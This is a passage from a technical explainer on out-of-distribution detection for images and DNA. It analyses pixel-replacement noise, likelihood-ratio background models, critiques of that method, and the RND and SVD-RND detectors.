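This matters more for DNA, because a quarter of the selected letters are replaced by the same letter. A rate of 0.1 then changes about 19 letters out of 250 instead of 25. This affects the paper's justification for its 10% mutation rate. Ren and colleagues mutated ordinary sequences at that rate to simulate OOD ones, citing estimates that the average identity between bacteria is 96.4% within a genus and 90.1% within a family, a broader group. Under the main text's rule, a mutated sequence agrees with its original at 90% of positions, which matches the family figure. Under Algorithm 1 it agrees at 92.5%, which is between the family and genus figures. Images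 have no similar biological reference for choosing $\mu$.

### How much of an image changes

A Fashion-MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a rate of 0.3 selects about 235 of them on average. The number varies from image to image with a standard deviation of about 13, so it falls between 210 and 260 for roughly 95% of images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 channel values, so a rate of 0.1 selects about 307 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 17.

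Those 307 are channel values, not pixels. Algorithm 1 decides independently whether to select the red, green and blue value of each pixel, so the probability that it selects none of a pixel's three values is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. It therefore selects at least one value in about 278 of the 1,024 pixels, or 27%. In nine out of ten of these, it selects only one channel, so the pixel usually takes on a random tint. At $\mu = 0.2$, which Choi, Yoon and colleagues used in their main comparison on CIFAR-10, it selects at least one value in almost half of all pixels.

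The same $\mu$ therefore changes more pixels in a colour image than in a greyscale one. A program that selected whole pixels and replaced all three channels would change only about 102 pixels at $\mu = 0.1$. Choi, Yoon and colleagues say that they select "pixels", which could mean either version, so comparing values of $\mu$ between papers requires checking the code.

The size of each error depends on the pixel's original value. Replacement shifts a black pixel by 127.5 on average, but a mid-grey one by only about 64. The noise is therefore most visible on the black backgrounds of Fashion-MNIST, where nearly every selected pixel becomes a grey or white speck.

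### What the noise destroys and what survives

Let $p(v)$ be the share of positions in the original image that have the value $v$. After replacement a position can have this value for two reasons. The coin may have passed over a position that already had it, which contributes $(1-\mu)\,p(v)$, or the coin selected the position and the new draw happened to be $v$, which contributes $\mu \times \tfrac{1}{256}$. The expected new distribution is therefore

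$$q(v) = (1-\mu)\,p(v) + \frac{\mu}{256}.$$

Under the main text's rule the second term is $\mu\,(1 - p(v))/255$, which is nearly the same unless one value dominates the image.

If half of a Fashion-MNIST image is pure black, a replacement rate of 0.3 reduces that share to about 35%. A value missing from the original now appears 0.9 times per image on average ($784 \times 0.3/256$). The histogram keeps its peaks, but they are 30% lower, and the replaced pixels are spread thinly and evenly across all values.

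Replacement moves the average brightness towards the middle of the range, from $m$ to $(1-\mu)\,m + 127.5\,\mu$. The average pixel value in Fashion-MNIST is about 73, and at $\mu = 0.3$ it rises to about 89. In CIFAR-10 it is about 121, already close to the middle, so replacement barely changes it. Choi, Yoon and colleagues assume that their perturbations don't change brightness, which is reasonable for the CIFAR-10 images they perturbed but would be wrong for darker datasets.

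The coarse layout also survives. The expected new value at each position is $(1-\mu)\,x_d + 127.5\,\mu$, so averaging many noisy copies of one image would give the same picture with less contrast. Averaging over a region of a single noisy copy has much the same effect. With $\mu = 0.3$, the new average of a 7×7 block of pixels is about 38 if the block was black and about 217 if it was white, each with a standard deviation of only about 10. The light body of a shirt therefore still stands out clearly from the dark area around it.

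Small-scale structure is damaged much more. At $\mu = 0.3$, the chance that neither of two neighbouring greyscale pixels is selected is 49%, and the chance that no pixel in a 3×3 patch is selected is only 4%. In a colour image, a 3×3 patch contains 27 channel values, so even at $\mu = 0.1$ only about 6% of patches have no values selected. Nearly all smooth gradients, clean edges and evenly coloured areas pick up specks.

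The discrete cosine transform from the previous section shows how replacement relates to blurring. On average, replacement multiplies every coefficient except $C_{00}$ by $1-\mu$. It also adds a random error of roughly the same size at every frequency, with a standard deviation between about 40 and 71 at $\mu = 0.3$, depending on the pixel values. In a typical photograph the largest low-frequency coefficients reach several hundred, so they remain recognisable, but most high-frequency coefficients are smaller than the error. Both perturbations therefore keep the broad shapes, but blurring removes fine detail and leaves the image smooth, while replacement hides the detail under grainy noise.

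A model trained on the noisy images learns the noise along with the shapes. Alibi Detect's *Likelihood Ratio Outlier Detection with PixelCNN++*, a worked example on Fashion-MNIST, trains a second model on images perturbed at a rate of 0.2. Images sampled from this model contain visible noise, whereas most samples from the model trained on clean images look like ordinary Fashion-MNIST pictures.

### Why replacement makes images harder to predict

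Blurring usually makes a pixel easier to guess from its neighbours, whereas random replacement makes it harder. We can make this more precise with entropy, the smallest average number of bits that any model or lossless compressor needs to describe an image from a given source.

A blur with fixed settings turns each image into exactly one blurred image, though several originals may give the same result if we round to whole pixel values. Blurring therefore can't increase the entropy. The same is true of SVD truncation and frequency truncation, provided the program resolves ties in a fixed way.

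Replacement can't decrease it. The easiest way to see this is to treat replacement as Seldon does, as the addition of random numbers with the remainder taken after division by 256. Call the list of added numbers $n$, with a zero at every position that the coin passed over. Anyone who knew $n$ could subtract it and recover the original image $x$ exactly from the noisy image $\tilde{x}$. Knowing $n$ can only reduce the remaining uncertainty about $\tilde{x}$, so

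$$H(\tilde{x}) \ge H(\tilde{x} \mid n) = H(x),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. Algorithm 1 works the same way if the added number at a selected position may also be 0.

We can also calculate how many bits the noise alone requires. Suppose we know the original image. Under Algorithm 1, each position keeps its value with probability $a = 1 - \tfrac{255}{256}\mu$ and takes each of the other 255 values with probability $\mu/256$. The entropy per position is then

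$$h(\mu) = -a \log_2 a - \frac{255\,\mu}{256} \log_2 \frac{\mu}{256}.$$

This comes to 1.26 bits at $\mu = 0.1$ and 3.27 bits at $\mu = 0.3$. No model can average fewer bits per dimension than this on the noisy images, however simple the originals were. The PixelCNN++ that Ren and colleagues trained on clean Fashion-MNIST averaged 2.92 bits per dimension on new clothing images, so an entirely black image with 30% of its values redrawn is harder to predict than an average clothing image.

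Algorithm 1 produces pure noise at $\mu = 1$, while extreme blurring leaves an image of one constant colour. Choi, Yoon and colleagues tested a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 on both kinds of image. With the likelihood as the score and the threshold set to accept 80% of CIFAR-10 images, the VAE wrongly accepted 98.8% of the constant images and 98.6% of SVHN images, but none of the noise. By this measure, SVHN behaves like the end point of blurring. Blurred stand-ins can therefore reproduce the VAE's mistake on SVHN, but noisy ones don't, because the likelihood already rejects pure noise.

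### A related test with orthogonal noise

Choi and Chung tested whether noise and blurring also have opposite effects on a detector that doesn't use likelihood. They took an RND detector trained on CIFAR-10 and measured its average uncertainty (its imitation error) on several altered versions of CIFAR-10 images.

To make the noisy versions, they drew a random vector $z$ from a bell-shaped distribution, with one entry for every value in the image $x$. They then removed the part of $z$ that points in the same direction as the image:

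$$z_{\text{orth}} = z - \frac{z^\top x}{x^\top x}\,x.$$

The result is orthogonal (perpendicular) to the image. It is scaled so that its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values) is a chosen percentage of the image's norm, then added to the image.

| Version of the CIFAR-10 images | Mean RND uncertainty (×10⁻⁵) | Change from original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.631 | |
| SVD-truncated | 5.190 | −7.8% |
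| Orthogonal noise, 5% of norm | 5.648 | +0.3% |
| Orthogonal noise, 10% | 5.795 | +2.9% |
| Orthogonal noise, 15% | 6.051 | +7.5% |
| Orthogonal noise, 20% | 6.437 | +14.3% |

Noise raised RND's uncertainty about the images, whereas SVD truncation lowered it. Choi and Chung ran the noise test 20 times and reported the run with the lowest uncertainty, so their figures for noise are conservative. The increase at 5% noise is tiny, but the steady rise up to 20% is unlikely to be due to chance.

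Making the noise orthogonal to the image changes it very little, because a random vector in 3,072 dimensions is already almost perpendicular to any given image, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Being nearly perpendicular to the image also doesn't distinguish the noise from blurring. If SVD truncation removes 4% of an image's total squared pixel value, the cosine between its change and the image has a magnitude of only 0.2. The test is therefore best read as a comparison between SVD truncation and ordinary Gaussian noise.

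The 14.3% increase was measured with Gaussian noise, which changes practically every value, mostly by a little, whereas random pixel replacement changes a few values, often by a lot. The overall strength is similar, since replacement at $\mu = 0.1$ changes a typical CIFAR-10 image by roughly 23% of its norm, measured on raw pixel values. But a neural network may respond quite differently to isolated specks than to faint grain everywhere, so we can't infer from the 14.3% increase how much replacement would raise RND's uncertainty.

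## The likelihood ratio and its background model

Ren and colleagues' background model came from their work on DNA. They had trained a network on sequences from ten known groups of bacteria, and it gave a high likelihood to many sequences from newly discovered groups. They traced the problem to GC-content, the share of a sequence's letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria and strongly affected the likelihood. A sequence from a new group could therefore get a high likelihood because of its GC-content, even if it contained no pattern typical of the known bacteria.

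They suspected that black pixels have the same effect in Fashion-MNIST. The likelihood would then mostly reflect how much of an image is black, and handwritten digits have even more black around them than clothes do.

### From two parts to one ratio

The argument starts by giving each of the $D$ positions in an image $x$ a hidden label $z_d$, either B for background or S for semantic. In a picture of a shirt, the black area would be background and the shirt semantic. The labels appear only in the argument, so nobody has to assign them to actual pixels.

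Ren and colleagues then assume that the two parts are independent, so that the likelihood is a product:

$$p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S).$$

A detector should score an image by the probability of its semantic part, $p(x_S)$, but a generative model gives only the product $p(x_S)\,p(x_B)$, which the background term $p(x_B)$ may dominate. The background model is meant to remove that term. Ren and colleagues assume that the right amount of noise destroys the semantic patterns but preserves the background statistics. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also presents it as an assumption that noise harms the background less than the foreground.

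Let $p_\theta$ be the main model, trained on clean images, and $p_{\theta_0}$ the background model, which has the same architecture but learns from noisy images. The log-likelihood ratio then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \underbrace{\log p_\theta(x_B) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_B)}_{\text{background part}} + \underbrace{\log p_\theta(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)}_{\text{semantic part}}.$$

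If both models score the background equally, the background part is zero and only the semantic part remains. Ren and colleagues also need $p_\theta(x_S)$ to be "more peaky" than $p_{\theta_0}(x_S)$, meaning that the main model should concentrate its probability on fewer patterns, because only it has seen intact clothes. A shirt should then score much higher under the main model than under the background model, while a digit should not. The detector flags images with a low ratio.

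With an autoregressive model such as PixelCNN++, we can calculate the ratio pixel by pixel:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \log \frac{p_\theta(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1})}{p_{\theta_0}(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1})} \approx \sum_{d:\, z_d = S} \log \frac{p_\theta(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1})}{p_{\theta_0}(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1})}.$$

The first sum is exact. The second follows if both models give nearly the same probability to each background pixel, given the pixels before it.

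This version doesn't need the independence assumption, since we can sort the terms of a sum into two groups whether or not the groups are independent. The assumption is clearly false for clothes, because the outline of a shirt determines where the black area ends.

Dividing an input into two sets of positions is also harder to justify outside Fashion-MNIST. GC-content is a property of a whole DNA sequence, and the same letter can contribute both to it and to a meaningful pattern. CIFAR-10 photographs don't have a uniform black background. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) analysed why a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 gives SVHN a high likelihood, and found that the model predicts pixel values more accurately in SVHN's images of house numbers than in CIFAR-10 photographs. This suggests that SVHN's likelihood is high because its pixels are predictable, whether they belong to a background or to a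 digit.

### Results on images and DNA

In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, the log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the proportion of black (zero-valued) pixels in an image, so a straight-line fit to that proportion would account for about 72% of the variance in log-likelihood. The images with the highest likelihood were mostly sandals in Fashion-MNIST and the digit 1 in MNIST, both of which are mostly black. This is strong evidence that the likelihood tracks a simple property of the image, but the black pixels may not be the cause, since a mostly black image is also simple in other ways.

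Ren and colleagues also drew heatmaps of how much each pixel contributed to the likelihood and to the ratio, for 16 random test images from each dataset. The black surroundings had the highest values in the likelihood maps, while the clothes and digits stood out in the ratio maps. For CIFAR-10 they chose the images with the highest likelihood, so those maps don't represent typical photographs.

The detection results below are means over ten training runs. L2 regularisation, which is optional for the background model, penalises large weights to discourage memorisation.

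| In-distribution against OOD | AUROC of likelihood | Ratio, noise only | Ratio, noise and L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | 0.089 | 0.973 (0.031) | 0.994 (0.001) |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 (0.032) | 0.930 (0.042) |
| Known against new bacteria | 0.626 | 0.732 (0.015) | 0.755 (0.005) |

The paper labels the numbers in brackets standard errors, but they are more likely standard deviations. Ten AUROCs that average 0.973 and can't exceed 1 have a standard error of at most 0.027, which is less than the 0.031 in the table. If the numbers are standard deviations, a designer who trains one pair of models on CIFAR-10 should expect a result typically 0.03 or 0.04 from the mean.

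The Fashion-MNIST result is also often given as 0.091 for likelihood and 0.996 for the ratio. These figures come from a single run, which Ren and colleagues used for their plots. In their appendix, they report that L2 regularisation raises the ratio's score from 0.973 to 0.996, but this compares a ten-run mean without regularisation to the single run with it. The ten-run mean with regularisation is 0.994.

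On images, noise alone turned a score that ranked nearly every pair wrongly into one that ranked over nine in ten correctly, without any class labels. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio also beat every classifier-based method in the comparison. The best of these scored 0.942 by measuring how far an image's internal features lie from those of the nearest known class. On CIFAR-10, however, an ensemble of 20 ordinary classifiers, which had the advantage of labels, scored 0.946, slightly above the ratio.

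The result also depends on implementation details that aren't part of the argument. For Fashion-MNIST, Ren and colleagues fed pixel values from 0 to 255 directly into the network. When they rescaled the values to between −1 and 1 and trained for 600,000 steps instead of 50,000, the mean AUROC was 0.936. They suggest that the unscaled version starts from weights that happen to produce a better background model.

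The ratio improved detection much less on DNA, although it largely removed the dependence on GC-content that had inspired the method. Detection was easier for bacteria that are genetically distant from the ten known groups, with a correlation of 0.57 between distance and AUROC. The ratio's AUROC was 0.904 for the genus *Moorea*, at a distance of 0.293 from the nearest known group, but only 0.535 for *Lelliottia*, at a distance of 0.095. An ensemble of 20 classifiers reached 0.866 on *Lelliottia*. Correcting for composition therefore doesn't guarantee that the ratio will distinguish close relatives.

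### How completely the background cancels

The heatmaps suggest that the background contributes little to the ratio, but they don't show whether it cancels. We can check this by working out what an ideal background model would do. These calculations follow from Algorithm 1 in Ren and colleagues' paper, though the paper doesn't include them.

The likelihood ratio cancels most of the effect of DNA composition. If 70% of a sequence's letters are G or C, split evenly within each pair, G has probability 0.35 and A has 0.15. A mutation rate of 0.1 changes these to 0.34 and 0.16. Under a main model that captures only the composition, a G scores $\log_2(0.35/0.15) = 1.22$ bits more than an A. In the ratio, the G contributes $\log_2(0.35/0.34) = 0.04$ bits and the A contributes $\log_2(0.15/0.16) = -0.09$ bits. The difference shrinks from 1.22 bits to about 0.13, which agrees with the finding that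 the ratio hardly depends on GC-content.

Black pixels don't cancel as neatly. Suppose the pixels so far make it certain that the next one is black. The main model gives black a probability of 1, which costs it 0 bits. But an ideal background model at $\mu = 0.3$ has to allow for the noise, so it gives black a probability of

$$0.7 + \frac{0.3}{256} \approx 0.701,$$

which costs 0.51 bits. The pixel therefore adds 0.51 bits to the ratio instead of nothing.

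A surprising pixel has the opposite effect. The noise can produce any pixel value, so the ideal background model assigns every value a probability of at least $0.3/256$. A pixel can therefore add at most $\log_2(256/0.3) \approx 9.74$ bits to the background model's negative log-likelihood, while the amount it can add to the main model's has no upper limit.

More generally, suppose the main model gives a pixel's actual value a probability $p$, and the background model can predict the clean value equally well from the pixels before it. The pixel then contributes

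$$\log_2 \frac{p}{0.7\,p + 0.3/256}$$

to the ratio. Some examples:

| Probability under main model | Cost to main model (bits) | Cost to background model (bits) | Contribution to ratio (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.51 | +0.51 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 2.50 | +0.50 |
| 1/32 | 5 | 5.44 | +0.44 |
| 1/256 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1/4,096 | 12 | 9.54 | −2.46 |
| 1/1,048,576 | 20 | 9.74 | −10.26 |

In this example, a certain pixel adds 0 bits to an image's negative log-likelihood, while a moderately uncertain one, such as a pixel in the weave of a jumper, adds 5. In the ratio, the two differ by only 0.07 bits, which removes most of the advantage that simple images have under the likelihood. Pixels count against an image in the ratio only when the main model gives them a probability below 1 in 256, the probability of a random guess. Because the ratio treats nearly all reasonably predictable pixels alike, it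 can correct the likelihood reversal without separating background from semantics.

This also fits the clothes that the ratio rated lowest. They were items with rare patterns, such as striped dresses and sandals with high ropes, which probably contain some very surprising pixels. A detector using the ratio would wrongly flag unusual clothes like these first.

About half of the pixels in Fashion-MNIST are black, compared with about four fifths in MNIST. If the model were certain of all of them, the leftover half-bit per black pixel would add about 200 bits to the ratio of an average piece of clothing and 320 bits to that of an average digit. That leaves a difference of about 120 bits in MNIST's favour, which the remaining pixels have to outweigh. The difference in likelihood is much larger, at about 1,000 bits per image ($1.28 \times 784$) in MNIST's favour.

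Ren and colleagues report that the ratios of MNIST images were concentrated around 0, while those of Fashion-MNIST images were mostly positive. With an ideal background model, a ratio near 0 would mean that the pen strokes lower the ratio about as much as the black pixels raise it, though Ren and colleagues don't give this explanation.

An image of one constant colour is a good test of the argument because it has no semantic content. If the argument is right, the image is all background, so its ratio should be close to 0 and the detector should flag it. According to the calculation, it should get the full bonus for every predictable pixel and look very familiar. Choi, Yoon and colleagues tested this with other generative models and a background model trained on noise. With Glow, the AUROC for constant images was 0.005 when the in-distribution data were Fashion-MNIST and 0.001 when they were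 CIFAR-10. With a VAE, it was 0.647 and 0.223, respectively. Glow's results are close to the worst possible AUROC of 0, and they agree with the calculation rather than the original argument.

### The limits of a single bell curve

The PixelCNN++ that Ren and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST could not represent the ideal background model exactly. For each pixel, the network outputs a location $m$ and a scale $s$, which define a bell-shaped curve called a logistic distribution. *PixelCNN++* (2017), the paper that introduced the model, converts this curve into probabilities for whole pixel values:

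$$P(v) = F\!\left(\frac{v + 0.5 - m}{s}\right) - F\!\left(\frac{v - 0.5 - m}{s}\right), \qquad F(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

Black, the lowest pixel value, gets all of the curve's area below 0.5, and white, the highest, gets all of it above 254.5. The model normally combines several such curves, but Ren and colleagues used only one for Fashion-MNIST and ten for CIFAR-10.

For a pixel that was certain before the noise, the ideal distribution has a tall spike at one value and a low, even probability everywhere else. A single bell curve doesn't have this shape, so training has to find a compromise. The compromise works well for a pixel that should be black, because everything below 0.5 counts as black and even a wide curve can give it a high probability. The curve with the lowest average loss gives black a probability of 0.69, so the pixel's loss is 0.54 bits, almost the same as in the ideal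 case.

A pixel that should be mid-grey (128) has no such advantage. A narrow curve would give the noisy values extremely low probabilities, so the best curve is wide, with $s \approx 18$, and gives the correct value a probability of only about 0.014. The background model therefore needs 6.2 bits to encode the pixel, compared with 0.51 for a black one. As a result, a perfectly predictable grey pixel would raise the ratio over ten times as much as a perfectly predictable black one.

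Real images of clothes are rarely perfectly predictable, so the true difference must be smaller. But many contain large areas of fairly even grey, which digits lack, and this would raise the ratio for clothes. Some of the excellent result for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST may therefore come from using a single curve rather than from the content of the images. Repeating the experiment with ten curves would test this. The CIFAR-10 result is less open to this doubt, since one of its ten curves can be wide enough to match the noise while others form the spike.

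### The ratio without a background and a foreground

Other work justifies the ratio without dividing the image at all. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from a standard identity. If images come from a distribution $Q$, their average log-likelihood under a model $P_\theta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -D(Q \,\|\, P_\theta) - H(Q).$$

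$H(Q)$ is the entropy of the images, the average number of bits needed to encode them with a perfect model. $D(Q \,\|\, P_\theta)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed because the model doesn't match their distribution, and it is never negative. A detector should respond to the divergence, but the likelihood also includes the entropy, so simple images can have a high likelihood under a model that fits them badly.

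Subtracting the log-likelihood under any other model $R$ removes the entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\!\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{r(x)}\right] = D(Q \,\|\, R) - D(Q \,\|\, P_\theta).$$

This cancellation is exact on average, and it doesn't matter what the background model has learned. What the background model has learned does matter for whether the ratio then detects anything. Let $P$ be the in-distribution data. The ratio is higher on average for in-distribution images than for OOD images if

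$$D(P \,\|\, R) - D(P \,\|\, P_\theta) > D(Q \,\|\, R) - D(Q \,\|\, P_\theta).$$

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem give a simpler condition. The main model should fit the training data well, and the background model should fit OOD images at least about as well as it fits in-distribution images. This condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose the main model fits in-distribution images perfectly and needs 500 extra bits for an OOD image, while the background model needs 200 extra bits for an in-distribution image and 300 for an OOD image. The background model fits OOD images worse, but the average ratios are +200 for in-distribution images and −200 for OOD images, so the detector still works.

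The same formula explains why the ratios for Fashion-MNIST were mostly positive. If the main model is accurate, the average ratio for in-distribution images is $D(P \,\|\, R)$, which can't be negative whichever background model we choose. So positive ratios are not evidence that the background model has isolated the semantics.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives another reason to use a ratio. If the exact distribution of OOD images were known, a test based on the ratio of an image's probability under that distribution to its probability under the in-distribution one would catch at least as many OOD images as any other test with the same rate of false alarms. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies the lemma to OOD detection and uses a proxy dataset because the true OOD distribution is unknown. A background model trained on noisy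 images can likewise be seen as a guess about what OOD images look like. In this view, the noisy images stand in for OOD data, though Ren and colleagues don't describe them that way.

Using likelihood alone also involves a guess about what OOD data look like. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood is the optimal detector if OOD data are uniformly distributed. Setting $\mu = 1$ gives the same ranking as likelihood alone, because a background model trained on pure noise gives every image the same score. Likelihood fails on house numbers and digits because they look nothing like uniform noise.

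A better main model won't necessarily solve this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that an image's likelihood, in general, gives no information about its ratio to the unknown OOD density. In one of the paper's experiments, a simple density model got steadily better at detecting OOD images as it was deliberately made to fit the in-distribution data less well.

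### Serrà and colleagues' objection

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, criticise the method on practical grounds. It requires training a second model for every type of training data and choosing two settings, the mutation rate and the strength of the L2 regularisation. Both models also need to capture the background equally well. The paper's own score replaces the second model with an ordinary file compressor.

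The complaint about training is fair, since Ren and colleagues estimate that their method takes twice as long to run as a single generative model. The complaint about settings is weaker, because L2 regularisation is optional and made no real difference on CIFAR-10. That leaves the mutation rate as the setting that matters, and Ren and colleagues tried only three values of it on images.

The requirement that both models capture the background equally well is the most serious part of the objection, because the original argument depends on it and the calculation for black pixels contradicts it. But the method can work without it. If the background model needs an extra half-bit for every predictable pixel, in clothes and digits alike, most of this excess is common to both and doesn't affect the ranking. The remaining difference must be smaller than the amount by which surprising pixels lower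 the OOD image's score. It evidently was in Ren and colleagues' experiments with PixelCNN++. It was not for constant images under Glow, because they contain no surprising pixels.

The objection correctly criticizes the argument, but it doesn't show that the ratio fails. It also applies to some extent to Serrà and colleagues' own score, which they interpret as a likelihood ratio with the compressor as a universal background model. A compressor and a neural network don't treat every kind of image equally either.

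### Blur or SVD truncation in place of noise

Ren and colleagues expected other types of noise to have a similar effect, but they didn't test blurring. Choi, Yoon and colleagues did, using VAEs trained on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.050 when the background model was trained on images with randomly replaced pixels, and between 0.913 and 0.947 when it was trained on images damaged by SVD truncation, frequency truncation or Gaussian blur. The original argument can't explain this difference, because most of its assumptions fit blurred images worse than noisy ones.

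The exception is the assumption that both models score the background equally, which fits blurred images better. Blurring changes an evenly coloured area only near its edges. An ideal background model trained on blurred images of clothes would therefore be as certain as the main model that a pixel far from any edge is black, and the pixel would add 0 bits to the ratio instead of 0.51. SVD truncation also leaves a single-colour image unchanged, but in an ordinary picture it may leave faint traces of the object in uniform areas, because it combines patterns that span the whole image.

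The assumption that the perturbation destroys the semantics is mostly wrong. The mild Gaussian blur in this experiment leaves objects recognisable, so a background model trained on blurred photographs can learn their shapes almost as well as the main model. The shapes then cancel in the ratio along with the background. SVD truncation is harsher but also preserves the largest shapes.

Training the background model on blurred images instead of noisy ones reverses the assumption that the main model is more peaked than the background model. Noise can't lower the entropy of the images, so a background model trained on noisy images has to spread its probability more widely than the main model. Blurring can't raise the entropy and usually lowers it, so a background model trained on blurred images can concentrate its probability on a smaller range of smooth images and give some of them a higher likelihood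 than the main model does.

With blurring, the ratio mainly measures fine detail. A sharp photograph of a dog contains edges and fur that are likely under the main model but unlikely under the background model, so its ratio is high. A smooth photograph of a house number is likely under the background model, so its ratio is low and the detector flags it. This works for CIFAR-10 against SVHN because the OOD images are smoother. It should fail for OOD images with more fine detail than the training data, because they would be even less likely under the background model than under the main model and so get a high ratio.

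The ratio with blurring also depends on the background model being imperfect. With noise, an ideal background model gives every image $x$ some probability, because the noise might happen to leave a clean copy of it untouched. For Fashion-MNIST at $\mu = 0.3$, the chance of this is $0.701^{784}$, so

$$p_{\theta_0}(x) \ge 0.701^{784}\, p_\theta(x)$$

if both models are ideal, and the ratio can't exceed about 400 bits for any image. No such limit exists for blurring. Hardly any sharp photograph could be the blurred version of another photograph, so an ideal model of blurred photographs would give nearly all sharp ones a probability of practically zero. Their ratios would be enormous whether they showed dogs or house numbers. In practice, a VAE allows for some error around each pixel it predicts, so sharp images get a low likelihood instead of none, and the ratio can still rank them by how sharp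 they are.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's argument still holds after the change, since the entropy cancels with any background model. Blurring also suits their condition on the background model, because a model of blurred photographs should fit smooth house numbers better than sharp CIFAR-10 images. The condition is much harder to meet with noise. Because of the 400-bit limit, the background model can't fit in-distribution clothes much worse than the main model does, so it probably fits OOD images less well than clothes. Detection then depends on the main model giving the OOD images a very low likelihood. This may be why noise failed with the VAE, which gives house numbers a high likelihood, but it doesn't explain why PixelCNN++, which does the same, reached 0.931 with noise.

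A difference between the two kinds of model might explain this. PixelCNN++ predicts each pixel from its neighbours, so one strange pixel among ordinary ones can greatly lower an image's likelihood. The VAE that Choi, Yoon and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 compresses each image into 200 hidden variables, far too few to record which of the 3,072 values the noise has replaced. Its background model may therefore learn little more than to reproduce ordinary images with a wider margin of error. This wider margin would lower the background likelihood most for smooth images, which the main VAE reproduces accurately, so they would seem even more familiar under the ratio than under likelihood alone. The AUROC for SVHN did fall slightly, from 0.081 with likelihood alone to 0.050 with the ratio, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

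## Training a detector to reject damaged images

A detector only needs a score that separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, whereas a background model has to assign a probability to every possible image. Choi and Chung therefore use damaged images more directly, by training one network to respond differently to them than to the originals.

### Random network distillation

They start from RND, which Yuri Burda and colleagues had introduced to encourage exploration in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. RND uses two networks that each turn an image into a long list of numbers.

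1. Give the target network $g$ random weights and never change them. Its outputs mean nothing, but the same image always produces the same output.
2. Train the predictor network $f$ to reproduce the target's outputs on the training images $D$, by minimising $\sum_{x \in D} \lVert f(x) - g(x) \rVert^2$.
3. Score a new image by the same squared error, $\lVert f(x) - g(x) \rVert^2$. A large error suggests that the image is OOD.

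The predictor is trained only on the training images, so its imitation should be worse on any others. The method needs no labels or OOD images.

Choi and Chung used the first 33 layers of ResNet-34, a standard image network, as the target. The predictor has the same layers plus two extra blocks, so it is probably large enough to copy the target almost exactly. If training produced such a copy, the error would be close to zero for every image and the detector would be useless. RND works only because training usually doesn't bring the predictor that close to the target.

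### Why truncated images look familiar

Choi and Chung designed their detector after finding that existing detectors score blurred images as more familiar than the originals. RND and a VQ-VAE (a VAE that encodes images with a limited set of discrete codes), both trained on CIFAR-10, had a lower loss on test images after SVD truncation with $K = 28$ than before.

With RND, this was true throughout training, as it was for SVHN images, so stopping earlier wouldn't have helped. The 7.8% reported above is the average difference for RND.

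It may seem odd that a predictor should imitate its target better on images it never saw than on the kind it practised on. A simplified version of RND shows how this can happen, although Choi and Chung don't give this explanation. Suppose both networks are linear, so that $f(x) = Fx$ and $g(x) = Gx$ for matrices $F$ and $G$. Let $C$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over the training images. If we train with very small steps for a time $t$, the difference between the matrices shrinks as

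$$F_t - G = (F_0 - G)\,e^{-2Ct}.$$

We can describe any image by its components $a_i$ along the eigenvectors of $C$, which are the directions in which the training images vary independently. With random starting weights, the expected score is then proportional to

$$\sum_i a_i^2\, e^{-4\lambda_i t},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the average of $a_i^2$ over the training images. The predictor learns quickly in directions where $\lambda_i$ is large and slowly where it is small. In photographs, the large values belong to gradual changes in brightness and the small ones to fine detail, so most of the remaining error comes from fine detail.

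Suppose there are only two directions, with $\lambda = 100$ for gradual changes and $\lambda = 1$ for fine detail, and training stops at $t = 0.025$. A typical image then scores $100\,e^{-10} + e^{-0.1} \approx 0.909$. Removing its fine detail cuts the score by a factor of about 200, to 0.0045. Adding noise raises the score, because it adds weight to the directions the predictor has barely learned.

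This matches Choi and Chung's results for both truncation and noise in direction, but not in size. Real networks are not linear, and a drop of 7.8% is far smaller than a change by a factor of 200.

### SVD-RND

SVD-RND, Choi and Chung's own detector, adds a second fixed random network. For every training image $x$ they make a truncated copy $\tilde{x}$. A single predictor then learns to imitate $g_0$ on the originals and $g_1$ on the copies, by minimising

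$$\sum_{x \in D} \lVert f(x) - g_0(x) \rVert^2 + \sum_{x \in D} \lVert f(\tilde{x}) - g_1(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2.$$

The score of a new image is its error against $g_0$ alone, $\lVert f(x) - g_0(x) \rVert^2$. If the image resembles the truncated copies, the predictor outputs something close to $g_1(x)$, which is unrelated to $g_0(x)$, so the error is large. Choi and Chung can also use several sets of copies, each with a different value of $K$ and its own random network.

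Unlike a background model, the predictor in SVD-RND is trained on both original and damaged images and can discard any information that doesn't help it match the two targets. Scoring an image takes one pass through $f$ and one through $g_0$.

In theory, though, the two methods are closely related. Let $p(x)$ be the density of the original images and $q(x)$ the density of the damaged ones. If the predictor could represent any function and had unlimited data, the best output for each image would be a weighted average of the two targets:

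$$f(x) = \frac{p(x)\,g_0(x) + q(x)\,g_1(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}.$$

Subtracting $g_0(x)$ and taking the squared length gives the score:
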